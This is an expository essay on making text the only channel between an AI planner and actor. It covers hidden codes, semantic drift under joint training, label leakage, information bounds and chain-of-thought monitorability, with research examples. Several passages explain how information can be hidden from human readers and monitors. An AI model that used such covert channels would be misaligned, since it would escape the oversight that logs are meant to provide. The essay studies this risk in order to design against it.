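# Making text the only path from planner to actor: design measures, what they block and what they cost

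## What it means for text to be the only path

Many AI agents divide their work between two modules. The planner observes the task, decides what should happen next and writes the decision down as text (the message). The actor, called the executor in some papers, reads the message and produces the actions, such as movements for a robot or file edits and mouse clicks for a software agent. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot control, describes a system named Hi Robot. When asked to "make me a sandwich", its planner writes steps such as opening the bread bag and picking up two slices, and its actor carries out each step. Designers could also pass computer code, which is precise but brittle, or pictures of the goal, which take a lot of computation to generate. According to the review, they currently favour natural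 language because it suits the vision-language models (networks that take in images and text and produce text) on which they build these systems.

The running example is a robot that does the laundry. In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smart home in which a robot receives requests such as "Wash my shirt". Its planner gets the request, the camera images, the elapsed time and a record of its own past orders. Every five seconds of simulated time, the planner issues a new order, lets the current one run, waits or ends the episode. In one version, it can also send a command straight to an appliance over the network. Between these moments, the actor, a network that turns images and an instruction into movements, follows the latest order, such as going to the washing machine or picking up the shirt. The design is still experimental, and neither of the two actors tested finished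 any of the 120 test episodes, with or without a planner.

A person who reads the messages can stop the robot before it acts on a bad order, and can later work out whether a ruined shirt came from a bad plan or from clumsy execution. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how language-model agents communicate, counts auditing and debugging among the main attractions of text. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot is transparent to the people around it only if its language agrees with its actions, and that success rates do not measure this agreement. A robot can finish the job even when its sentences have little to do with its movements. The reader therefore wants the messages to contain everything that passes from planner to actor. If they contain only part of it, the robot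 may do something the log does not explain, even though nothing in the log looks wrong.

### Isolation and fidelity

The wish to make text the only path from planner to actor contains two requirements, which people often confuse. Isolation means that no route other than the message leads from planner to actor. Fidelity means that the message has the effect its words describe, so an order to pick up the shirt makes the actor pick up the shirt. An engineer can check much of isolation by inspecting the actor's inputs. Knowing what those inputs are isn't enough to establish fidelity, because fidelity depends on how the actor behaves.

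Text can be the actor's only input and still mislead a person who reads it. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) describes a small game in which a planner sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The actor sees only the message and presses a red or a blue button. The pair earns a reward for red after a triangle and for blue after a square, whatever the message said. One perfect strategy is to use the words in their ordinary sense. Another is a private code that swaps their meanings, so that the planner sends "push blue" for a triangle and the actor presses red when it reads "push blue". The actor is equally isolated in both cases, but a person who reads the log of the second pair will predict the wrong button every time.

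A pair could end up there through joint training, in which planner and actor learn at the same time from the same reward, so each adapts to the other's current behaviour. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which a score would change if that parameter moved slightly. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for results, and the system tries different choices and shifts towards those that earned more.

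In the button game the arithmetic fits on a line. Let p be the probability that the planner sends the word that English calls for, and q the probability that the actor presses the button that the word names. With triangles and squares equally common, the expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in p is proportional to q − ½, and its slope in q is proportional to p − ½. So the planner moves towards plain English if the actor already follows English more than half the time, and towards the swapped code if the actor follows it less than half the time. The actor responds to the planner in the same way. Neither slope depends on what people mean by "red". That meaning can affect the result only through the starting values of p and q, and joint training can move the planner and actor away from those values, which is known as semantic drift.

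Fidelity can also hold without isolation. Suppose the laundry robot follows every written order exactly, but the planner also uses a second connection to control which room the robot passes through on the way and how long it stays there. The log would be accurate but incomplete.

Anyone who watched a few rounds of the button game could work out the swapped code. A hidden code is more worrying. It is information in a message that the actor can use but an equally able outside reader cannot. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, covers two types under "encoded reasoning": text that a monitor cannot decode, and text that reads normally but contains extra information. It also lists reasoning that takes place in a model's internal numbers and never reaches the text, which isolation and fidelity do not prevent. Messages that satisfy both requirements accurately record what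 the planner ordered, but they may not show why it gave those orders.

### The routes to close

What could carry information from the planner, or about the task, to the actor?

- The form and wording of the message. English has many ways to give the same order, with different synonyms, word order, punctuation and layout. The choice among them can carry information that a person who reads only for the order will miss.
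- Its meaning. This is the proper route, but it has room for extras too. If two orders are equally sensible, such as which of two shirts to load first, the planner can pick one for reasons that have nothing to do with laundry, and the pick then tells the actor something about those reasons.
- A private convention that planner and actor learned in joint training, like the swapped buttons. Here the words themselves come to do something new.
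- Shared activations or caches. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, and a cache stores some of them for reuse. *H-VLA* (2026) describes a robot system that plans in target positions for the arm instead of sentences. Its motion module receives the next target and, beside it, internal features of the vision-language model. If a designer put a sentence in place of the target and kept the rest, the features would go straight past the sentence. Liu puts the raw capacity of one such internal state at more than 40,000 bits, against roughly 15 for one token, the word or word fragment in which language models write. That is a count of storage; how much of it another network could use is a separate matter.
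- The actor's own view of the task. A robot has to see the shirt in order to grasp it, and in *τ0-VLA* (2026), as in most such systems, the actor takes camera images and the robot's own body state together with the written order. The actor that Wulff and colleagues trained also receives the original request. An actor with that much in front of it could work out the job for itself and treat the message as commentary.
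- Shared memory, files and devices. A software planner may write a file that the actor later opens. In the simulated home of Pyo and colleagues, a network command to the washing machine changes the display on its control panel, and the actor's camera may have that panel in view. The designers wanted the display to match the machine, of course, but it is still a place where one module can leave a mark and the other can find it.
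- Timing and message length. At each five-second query the laundry planner either sends a new order or does not, which is worth up to one bit to an actor that keeps track of time. The average human demonstration of a full task in *PAIR* lasted 130.5 seconds, long enough for about 26 queries and so about 26 bits. A log without time stamps would lose them all. The length of a message works similarly: a free choice among 50 lengths is worth at most log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits.

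Closing every route from planner to actor except the message would achieve isolation. The wording, the meaning and the private convention would remain as routes because they are part of the message, and the reader depends on fidelity for those.

### How much a message can carry

Once isolation holds, a theorem of information theory limits how much information the planner can convey to the actor. Let X be what the planner knows, M the message and A the actor's actions. The entropy H(M) is the average number of bits needed to record which message was sent. With n possible messages, it is at most log₂(n), which it reaches when all n are equally likely. The mutual information I(X;M) is the average number of bits by which seeing the message reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when X and M are independent.

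Under isolation the three form a chain, X → M → A, in which the actions depend on X only through the message. The data processing inequality then states:

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;M) ≤ H(M).

The proof is short. Count the information that M and A together give about X in two orders, and the totals must agree:

I(X;A) + I(X;M|A) = I(X;M) + I(X;A|M).

The bar means "given". The last term measures how much someone who already has the message can still learn about X from the actions, and isolation is the condition that this term equals zero. The second term on the left cannot be negative, so under isolation I(X;A) cannot exceed I(X;M). The other half of the inequality holds because the amount of uncertainty a message can remove is limited by how much the message itself can vary.

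In a larger experiment with a strategy game, Jacob and colleagues let the planner choose only from the 500 instructions that human players had used most often. Each message from such a menu carries at most log₂(500) bits, or about 9. A 50-token message in free text could hold far more, about 750 bits at Liu's figure of about 15 bits per token. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, and get roughly 1,101 bits. These figures are upper limits, and ordinary prose carries much less because most strings of tokens are not sentences that anyone would write. But the 750-bit limit is more than eighty times what is needed to pick one of 500 instructions, and the spare capacity could carry extra information.

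The amount of information a planner can pass also grows with the number of messages. If the laundry planner used a menu of 500 orders and sent a new one at each of its 26 queries, it could pass about 233 bits over one task. Limiting each message to about nine bits therefore does not guarantee that a 100-bit secret stays hidden from the actor.

Hardly any real system is a pure chain, because the actor usually has a view of its own. In the strategy game the actor can face as many as 10²⁴ possible actions in a turn. To name one of them outright would take about 80 bits, and the message supplies nine at most; the rest has to come from the actor's own sight of the map and from what it learned in training. Call that sight V. If the actor depends on the planner's knowledge only through M and V, the inequality survives in a conditional form:

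I(X;A|V) ≤ I(X;M|V) ≤ H(M).

This bounds what the planner adds to what the actor can already see. It doesn't cover anything the planner put into V beforehand, such as a changed display on the washing machine, so a designer who relies on the bound must first find out what the planner can alter in the actor's surroundings.

The theorem also implies a drawback. Tran and Kiela (2026) use it in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to show that an ideal reader with only the messages can never beat an ideal reader with the full context that the messages came from. They add that actual models use long or noisy contexts poorly, so a good message can sometimes help by leaving things out.

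The inequality does not show whether a person can read the message. In the button game with equally common shapes, the English strategy and the swapped code each carry one bit from shape to button, so the inequality applies equally to both, although an English reader is always right about the first and always wrong about the second. Shortening the menu to 500 well-formed instructions does not fix this, because the instructions are only labels in the theorem, and a planner and actor could shuffle what each one does without changing any bit count.

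*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The mutual information between that reasoning and the property the monitor is looking for limits how much reading it can improve the monitor's accuracy. It doesn't guarantee any improvement, because an actual monitor may be unable to extract the information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares readers instead of counting bits. It uses a measure called usable information, which is how much a message improves the decisions of a given class of readers.

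## Training the actor separately from the planner

A designer can help instructions keep their ordinary meaning by training the actor on human examples and then freezing it, so its parameters stay fixed while the planner learns. Some people write instructions, others carry them out, and the actor learns to respond as the second group did. The laundry robot's actor would learn "pick up the shirt" from recordings of people who picked up shirts on request. Later rewards for clean laundry could not change how the actor responds to that instruction.

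In the button game, the reward does not depend on what the words mean. Only human examples tie "push red" to the red button, and joint training keeps changing the actor after those examples run out. Freezing the actor guards against a private code, which can form only if both models are learning. If the planner starts to send "push blue" for a triangle, a frozen actor that has learned English presses blue, the pair gets no reward, and training moves the planner back towards English. An engineer who has tested a thousand orders on a frozen actor can also rely on the results after the planner changes or is replaced, whereas an actor that keeps learning would need retesting after every round of training.

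Training the actor separately can limit its skill, because an actor that only imitates people is limited by how well those people performed its role. Jacob and colleagues raise this objection in their work on latent language policies, which are agents that use a planner's text to connect what they observe to what they do. They wanted actors that improve through reward, so they had to find out when training with reward destroys the meaning of the text.

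### When joint training reverses the words

The button game allows an exact answer. Here again p and q are the probabilities that the planner and the actor follow English. It helps to measure both from the halfway point, with u = p − ½ and v = q − ½. The expected reward, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), then becomes ½ + 2uv. Its slope in u is 2v and its slope in v is 2u, so with very small training steps, and time in suitable units, joint training follows

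du/dt = v and dv/dt = u.

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

d(u + v)/dt = u + v and d(u − v)/dt = −(u − v).

The sum u + v therefore grows exponentially in its initial direction, while the difference between the two parameters shrinks toward zero. Since u + v equals p + q − 1, the outcome depends on whether p + q starts above or below 1. Both p and q rise to 1 if it starts above, and the pair ends up with plain English, whereas both fall to 0 if it starts below, and the pair ends up with the swapped code. This is Proposition 1 of Jacob and colleagues. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, one parameter reaches its limit first, and the slope then pushes the other to the same limit.

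An actor can therefore start out following English more often than not and still end up reversing it. Suppose the planner uses words in their English sense with probability p = 0.3, and the actor reads them that way with probability q = 0.6. The sum is 0.9, and the reward is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. At first p rises to about 0.33, because the actor follows English more often than not. Meanwhile q falls, because the actor is learning from a planner that reverses the words about two times out of three. Once q drops below 0.5, p falls too, and both end at 0. The reward is then 1, the maximum, but a person who reads the log as ordinary English is wrong about every button.

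Freezing the actor at 0.6 makes the reward 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which rises with p. Training therefore moves the planner entirely to plain English, where the reward stops at 0.6. The words keep their meaning, but the reward is 0.4 below the maximum, entirely because of the actor's poor command of English. With an actor frozen at 0.95, the ceiling would be 0.95. Joint training from that start would also be safer, since any planner above 0.05 would satisfy the condition for English. Better human data thus reduces both the reward lost by freezing and the need to freeze. But freezing also preserves the actor's mistakes. If the actor is frozen at 0.4, the planner gets the highest reward by swapping the words.

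Jacob and colleagues also found a way to let the actor keep learning. They add a second task with the rewards reversed, blue for a triangle and red for a square, and give each task its own planner while both planners share one actor. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two planners send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. These messages are correct English for the original task and wrong for the reversed one. The slope of the total reward in q is then proportional to p₁ − p₂. If the planners start out equal, this slope is initially zero because the effects of their bad habits on the actor cancel. But if q is above ½, training on the original task raises p₁ and training on the reversed task lowers p₂, so p₁ − p₂ becomes positive and q rises. Starting from p₁ = p₂ = 0.3 and q = 0.6, all three modules end up using plain English, with full reward on both tasks. In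 this result, Proposition 2, the planners' starting value does not affect where the actor ends up.

The proof requires p₁ and p₂ to start equal. If p₁ begins at 0.3 and p₂ at 0.6, the actor's slope is negative from the first step, q drops below ½ before training has corrected the planners, and the words end up reversed in both tasks. The tasks must also conflict, because two tasks that both require red for a triangle affect the actor exactly as one task would. Each module in this model has only one parameter, so the actor can either keep both meanings or swap both. Jacob and colleagues leave the theory of richer modules to future work and use a strategy game to see what happens in practice.

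### Orders in a strategy game

The human examples came from Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*. In their game, a version of MiniRTS, a player mines resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. Two people played one side together against scripted opponents. One wrote instructions in free English but couldn't control the army, and the other moved the units and was supposed to complete the instructions rather than to win. An actor trained on people who played to win might have learned to ignore bad orders. The researchers also screened new players with scripts that checked, for example, whether a player told to build a barrack did so, and the instructing player could issue a warning when a partner strayed from the orders.

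Hu and colleagues used 5,392 games in which some people wrote instructions and others carried them out. The games contained 76,045 instructions, each followed by roughly seven actions. They trained a planner to imitate the people who wrote the instructions and an actor to imitate those who followed them. The pair won 57.9% of its games against a model that imitated human actions without using language, and lost 30.5%. Much of that advantage came from reading the words. When the actor treated each instruction as an unanalysed label, so that "build 3 dragons" had nothing in common with "build 2 dragons", the win rate fell to 49.6%.

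Even after training on human data, the actor sometimes acted without an instruction. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to human players who had done the same and partly to the actor's failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. Both modules also see the game state, so the experiment concerns fidelity and provides little evidence about isolation.

Jacob and colleagues started from imitation models of this kind and trained them further against scripted opponents, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. In joint training, one planner and one actor learned together under one set of rules. For multitask training, they varied which units beat which, gave each set of rules its own planner and had three planners share an actor. The planners started from the same values, as in Proposition 2. The table below gives win rates in per cent; its last two columns come from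 runs with three times as many games.

| Rules | Imitation only | Joint | Multitask | Joint, longer | Multitask, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| Variant G | 11.6 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| Variant H | 26.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 83.5 |
| Variant J | 14.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Imitation loses by a wide margin in every setting, most clearly under rules that the human players never saw. This is strong evidence that freezing an agent at the level of its human data greatly reduces its performance. It doesn't show how much freezing only the actor would reduce performance, because the imitation planner learned nothing from reward either. Jacob and colleagues report no win rate for a planner trained by reward with the imitation actor frozen, which is the result a defender of freezing would want to see.

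Multitask training's lead over joint training also depends on whether games are counted per set of rules or in total. Both methods had 15,000 games per set of rules, so the multitask actor had played 45,000 in all. A joint pair with 45,000 games under the original rules won 86.9%, compared with the multitask pair's 76.5%. On variant H, joint training did better than multitask training with either 15,000 or 45,000 games.

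To test whether the actors still understood English, which win rates don't show, the researchers paired each actor with planners it had not trained with. With the imitation planner, which uses language as the human players did, the jointly trained actor won 48.4% of games under the original rules and the multitask actor won 60.7%. In three more tests, with planners tuned to rules that neither actor had trained on, the multitask actor led by 13 to 16 percentage points. The joint actor trained for 45,000 games won 59.2% with the imitation planner, so the multitask actor keeps a small lead there when both have played the same number of games.

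These results are also a reason not to freeze the actor. The same imitation planner won 30.3% of games with the imitation actor and 48.4% with the jointly trained one. Joint training had changed what some messages meant, but it had also made the actor considerably more useful to a planner that spoke as people do. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with language, since an actor that can see the map can get better at fighting regardless of its orders. On variant D, the multitask actor still won 33.2% of games when it took orders from a random planner. It won 88.3% with the planner tuned to that variant's rules, so it was using the messages.

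Jacob and colleagues then looked at single words. They sampled messages that told the actor to build a named unit and recorded which unit it built. The error for each name is the probability that the actor built a different unit. Summed over all the unit names, so that the total can exceed 1, the error was 2.98 for the joint actor and 1.98 for the multitask actor. Multitask training therefore reduced the error by about a third. There is no matching total for the actor before reward training, so some of the remaining error may have come from imitation.

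This drift occurred even though both modules began with human meanings, which by the logic of Proposition 1 should have prevented it. It was possible because a MiniRTS actor can change the meaning of one word and keep the rest. Jacob and colleagues noticed that "swordsman" had shifted more than other words, towards spearmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an actor that misreads the order wins a little more often, and reward reinforces the mistake. A planner and actor that start with good English can therefore still lose the meaning of any word if misreading it increases reward.

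The planner could only send instructions from a fixed menu of 500 that human players had written, so its messages could not also drift in form by becoming ungrammatical or nonsensical. Jacob and colleagues restricted it this way to study meaning by itself, and they warn that a planner free to write anything might drift in form as well.

### Named labels in place of sentences

Image classifiers allow a cleaner experiment, because some of them work with messages that are just short lists of named labels. A concept bottleneck model has one network that looks at a picture and predicts labels chosen by people, such as whether a bird has a pointed beak. Another network sees only the labels and names the species. The two stand in the same relation as planner and actor, with isolation built in. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*,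 set out three ways to train them:

- Independent training fits the planner to the labels that people gave each picture, and fits the actor to those same human labels. The actor never sees the planner's output until training is over.
- Sequential training fits the planner to the human labels first. The actor then learns from the labels that the finished planner predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises the error on the final answer plus λ times the error on the labels. The number λ sets how much the labels count.

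Joint training leaks, as one would expect. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a task with three independent yes-or-no facts in which the answer is yes if at least two of them hold. They gave the model labels for only two of the facts. Two correct labels settle the answer half the time and leave a coin toss otherwise, so an honest actor can be right in at most 75% of cases. The jointly trained model got above 90% as long as λ was small. The labels for the two named facts had come to carry information about the missing one. (Some designers give such missing information a channel of its own.)

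In a test of sequential training, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a planner to answer whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five. They then removed every four and five from the training and test pictures, so the right answer to both questions was always no. The actor had to decide from the planner's answers whether the digit was odd or even. Since odd and even digits were equally common, it should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time, although nobody had trained the planner to tell odd from even.

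The leak came through soft labels, which give a degree of confidence, such as 0.08, whereas hard labels give only yes or no. The planner's confidence that a digit is a four depends on how far the picture lies from its learned boundary between fours and other digits. Different digits lie at different distances, and the actor learned to infer those distances from the labels. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, accuracy on the final task was 74.5% with correct hard labels, 95.9% with soft labels from a sequentially trained planner, and 99.3% for a model with direct access to the data.

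This result counts against one kind of separate training, in which the designer withholds the reward from the planner but trains the actor on the planner's messages. In this sequential scheme, the planner has no information about the task, but the actor picks up the extra signal by learning from that particular planner's output. An actor trained independently, on human data alone, would have seen the labels "no" and "no" for every digit and could have learned nothing from them about odd and even. The result is therefore not evidence against training the actor only on human data, though it is sometimes taken to show that separate training in general doesn't work.

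Rounding the labels to yes or no also helps. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even test, accuracy was 67.3% with soft (unrounded) labels and 50.5% with hard (rounded) ones. But rounding removes real uncertainty as well as the leak. In one artificial data set, the label was truly uncertain for a whole class of items, so the planner's uncertainty was itself the clue. Accuracy there was 51.9% with hard labels and 99.7% with soft ones. To preserve the uncertainty, Lockhart and colleagues ran the planner many times with random parts of the network switched off, rounded each answer to yes or no, and averaged the results. This raised accuracy on the uncertain items to 95.2%, while accuracy on the odd-or-even test stayed at chance.

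They conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they also tried meaningless labels, each recording only which side of a random plane a picture's pixel values fell on. With one such label, rounded, an actor told odd from even digits with 55.8% accuracy, and with a hundred it reached 78.3%. The soft versions reached 92.4%. A hundred arbitrary yes-or-no answers reveal a lot about where a picture lies, even if each answer is correct. Written messages resemble hard labels because they are made of discrete words, but a paragraph contains many words.

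### How a planner learns a frozen actor's habits

Experiments with free text support the worry about joint training. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained networks that already produced natural language to translate through an intermediate language. They found that rewarding only task success could make the networks' messages drift far from natural language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) measured the effect in a game where one network translates French into English and another translates that English into German. Joint training raised the German output's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by 11.32 points, but lowered the intermediate English's score by 10.2 points.

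Freezing either the planner or the actor stops the two from changing together, but it also gives the one still training a fixed partner whose weaknesses it can learn. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) saw both effects in *Deal or No Deal?*, which used a game where two agents bargain by chat over books, hats and balls. They froze one agent because training both had led the agents away from human language. Reward training then raised the learner's average score against its frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3. It did slightly better than before in the deals that people accepted, but the share of talks ending in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues describe agents trained by imitation, as the partner was, as too willing to compromise, and the learner had probably discovered how far it could push one. Bargaining is partly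 a contest, so a planner has less reason to exploit a cooperative actor in this particular way.

The most direct test used a cooperative game. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained actors to use a caption to pick one of three pictures of coloured shapes, a task where guessing would be right 33% of the time. They froze one actor and trained a planner to write captions that made it choose correctly, then gave the captions to another actor trained in the same way on different examples. When the planner could use only the 15 word units that occur in ordinary captions of such pictures, the first actor chose correctly 90% of the time and the unfamiliar one 80%. When the planner had a vocabulary of about 51,000 units, the figures were 94% and 36%, and only 1% of what it wrote overlapped with the vocabulary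 of ordinary captions.

A learning planner and a frozen actor ended up with a language that even a near-identical actor could not interpret. The frozen actor had been trained on normal captions, but it also responded to other strings in ways nobody had chosen. Wang and colleagues found that it was very confident in those responses too, so the planner received as much reward for a nonsense string that happened to work as for a proper description. Nothing in the planner's training favoured English. The argument that a private code requires two learners therefore holds only for messages that human data covers. Outside that range, the planner can find a code that the frozen actor already responds to.

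One remedy was to train the planner against many frozen actors at once. Each actor had been trained on different examples from different random starting values, so they responded similarly to ordinary captions but differently to nonsense, and a string that worked on only one of them no longer earned a high reward. With 30 actors, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar actors closed. The overlap with ordinary caption vocabulary rose from 1% to 48%, though that left about half the output outside it. Randomly switching off parts of a single actor to imitate a group took less compute but did not help.

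Results depend heavily on whether the planner starts with English and how much of the planner reward can change. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a planner described one of two cartoon scenes so that an actor could tell which was meant. When a planner with no human language was trained jointly with its actor, the actor chose correctly 98% of the time, but people given the planner's messages chose correctly only 50% of the time, which is chance. The paper also tested planners built on a captioning model that had learned from human captions, training some with an actor that was also learning and others with a frozen actor that had learned from well-chosen human captions. The table gives the share of correct choices.

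| Planner | People, after joint training | People, after training with frozen actor | Frozen actor itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner changed by reward, with a penalty for leaving its earlier language | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Captioner trained on captions and reward together | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Fixed captioner; reward trains only the choice among its captions | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the choice based on a learned model of the actor | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

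Freezing the actor raised people's scores by five or six points in two rows and made little difference in the others. If each figure rests on 400 human judgements, as those for joint training did, a three-point difference could easily be chance. The frozen actor also scored higher than people in every row, by as much as 12 points, so each planner had learned something that worked on this actor and not on human readers. The choice of planner mattered more than the freeze. A planner that could only choose among 20 captions from a fixed captioning model did better with people, even after joint training, than any planner whose captioning model had been changed by reward. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that this method needs a captioner that offers suitable sentences, and they expect it to do badly with a general language model whose suggestions may not fit the situation.

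The planner and actor can develop private meanings even for fluent, true sentences. In a further experiment, the planner could choose only among captions that people had written for the correct picture, so every message was fluent and true. With picture processing fixed, the success rate was 92% with people and 88% with the actor. When joint training could also adjust how both modules processed the pictures, success with the actor rose to 96%, while success with people fell to 88%. In one case the planner sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. The actor still chose correctly, perhaps because the pair had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat or a darker image. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. Limiting the planner to a menu of human sentences, as in MiniRTS, cannot prevent it, and freezing the actor prevents only the part that would require the actor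 to change.

A planner can adapt to an actor without its text becoming nonsense. In *Know your audience* (2022), planners built on language models adapted to actors that received pictures cropped, blurred or without colour. The planners' captions mostly stayed readable and accurate, with some repetition and odd grammar. The text degraded much less than in Wang and colleagues' result, and planners built on language models are also closer to what designers build now.

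Existing systems differ in whether they train the actor together with the planner. *PilotRL* (2025) trains a language-model agent to follow plans and to write them in separate stages, then optimises the two together to improve their coordination. It scores the result on task completion and efficiency, so a change in what a plan's words mean would not lower the score if the agent still did the task as well. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses a solver program for planning problems written in a formal language. This is in effect the most rigid actor possible, because the solver cannot drift and every line of its input has a fixed meaning. Even so, a model that learns from the solver's feedback can translate a user's request into a problem that is solvable but differs from the one the user described. The researchers therefore trained the same model to judge whether its translations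 were faithful as well as solvable.

*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) comes closest to the arrangement that this view recommends. It trains the planners but uses Qwen3-8B, a general language model, as the actor with no further training for the tasks. Such an actor has learned English from far more text than a few thousand captions of coloured shapes, so there should be fewer strings that it responds to arbitrarily. The planners must also write in a structured format with required fields. For comparison, the experimenters used Claude Sonnet 5 as the actor, with the same inputs and budgets. Swapping actors can expose a planner that has adapted to how one actor responds, provided that the new actor depends on the plan. Here both actors also receive the goal and the current observation, so a capable one could make up for a plan it only partly understood.

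## Cutting the learning signal between planner and actor

A frozen module stops improving, so some designers let both modules keep learning but try to ensure that training never rewards the planner for results achieved through a hidden code. The laundry planner would still learn to write sensible orders, and the actor would still learn to carry them out. But if a shirt came out clean because of an odd choice of words, the planner would not become more likely to choose those words again.

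The actor's results can change the planner in two ways. Backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients, works backwards from an error in the actor's output through every calculation that contributed to it, including the planner's. In reinforcement learning, a reward can also change the planner without any gradient passing through the actor, by making whatever the planner wrote before a good result more likely. The reward can therefore still change the planner when backpropagation from actor to planner is blocked.

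### What a stop-gradient blocks

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged, but backpropagation treats the value as a constant. Suppose the planner turns an observation x into a number m = wx, and the actor turns m into an action a = vm. Both learn by reducing the squared error L = (a − t)², where t is the right action. With x = 1, w = 2, v = 3 and t = 5, the action is 6 and the error is 1. The gradients are

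∂L/∂v = 2(a − t)m = 4 and ∂L/∂w = 2(a − t)vx = 6.

A stop-gradient on m changes only the second figure, which becomes 0. The actor still receives 2, produces 6 and has a gradient of 4.

Cutting the learning signal therefore prevents the actor's errors from shaping the planner's messages, but it doesn't limit what the messages contain or what the actor learns to take from them. In the odd-or-even test, information leaked even though the planner had already finished training and received no learning signal from the actor.

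When the planner writes ordinary text, backpropagation already stops at the message, so adding a stop-gradient after the sampled text has no effect. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves the drawn token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a very different one, so there is no usable gradient through the draw.

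Some designers want the slope back because it gives the planner more detailed feedback than a single reward, so they replace sampling with a differentiable substitute. A common one is Gumbel-softmax. If the planner gives token i the probability πᵢ, the method adds random noise gᵢ to the logarithm of each probability and computes

bᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

Each bᵢ is the share of one token in a blend. When the temperature τ is close to zero, one token makes up almost the whole blend, as in ordinary sampling. A higher τ spreads the blend across more tokens. Because the shares change smoothly with the planner's parameters, the actor's errors can flow back to the planner.

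A blend of tokens can carry extra information, as the soft labels could in the classifier experiments. A variant called straight-through sends a single token forward and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. Its log looks the same as one from ordinary sampling, so an auditor has to read the training code to find out whether gradients could flow from the actor back to the planner.

### Knowledge insulation in robot models

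Robot builders also use stop-gradients, but to protect what the planner has learned from web data. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The planner is a vision-language model, and the actor is a smaller, untrained network attached to it that produces continuous arm movements. If the actor's errors flow back into the planner, they damage that knowledge. π0, an earlier model without the stop-gradient, was told to put a spoon in a bin and grasped a piece of trash instead. Freezing the planner, which had been trained on no robot data, didn't work either. Driess and colleagues report 0% performance for that version.

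They instead give the planner its own training targets, namely robot actions broken into tokens and general image-and-text data. The actor learns continuous movements at the same time and reads the planner's internal state through attention layers. In such a layer, each position in the network compares a query with the keys of other positions and takes a weighted average of their values. With subscript p for the planner and a for the actor, the actor computes its comparison with the planner as Qₐ sg(Kₚ)ᵀ and then forms

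Eₐ = Wₐₚ sg(Vₚ) + Wₐₐ Vₐ,

where Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, the W are the attention weights, and sg is the stop-gradient. If an engineer deleted both sg marks from the finished model, the robot would move exactly as before. The planner's activations flow forward to the actor, and no sentence stands between them.

Knowledge insulation depends on the actor using the planner's activations. Driess and colleagues consider cutting the learning signal sensible only if the planner also learns to predict actions, because its activations will then contain enough information for the actor to infer which actions to take. Despite its name, the method is therefore a poor model for anyone who wants text to be the only path from planner to actor.

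Cutting the signal seems to be a good way to train robots. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance, which more than offset the roughly 20% extra computation that the second set of targets requires. In a test with household items and drawers in unfamiliar rooms, versions without the cut had trouble following instructions. On other tasks, a version without it followed them well as long as its training included general image-and-text data, so the cut isn't the only way to preserve a planner's command of language. Even the insulated model sometimes failed to follow instructions. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes the same cut in the later model π0.6, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists it among refinements that apply across several families of robot model.

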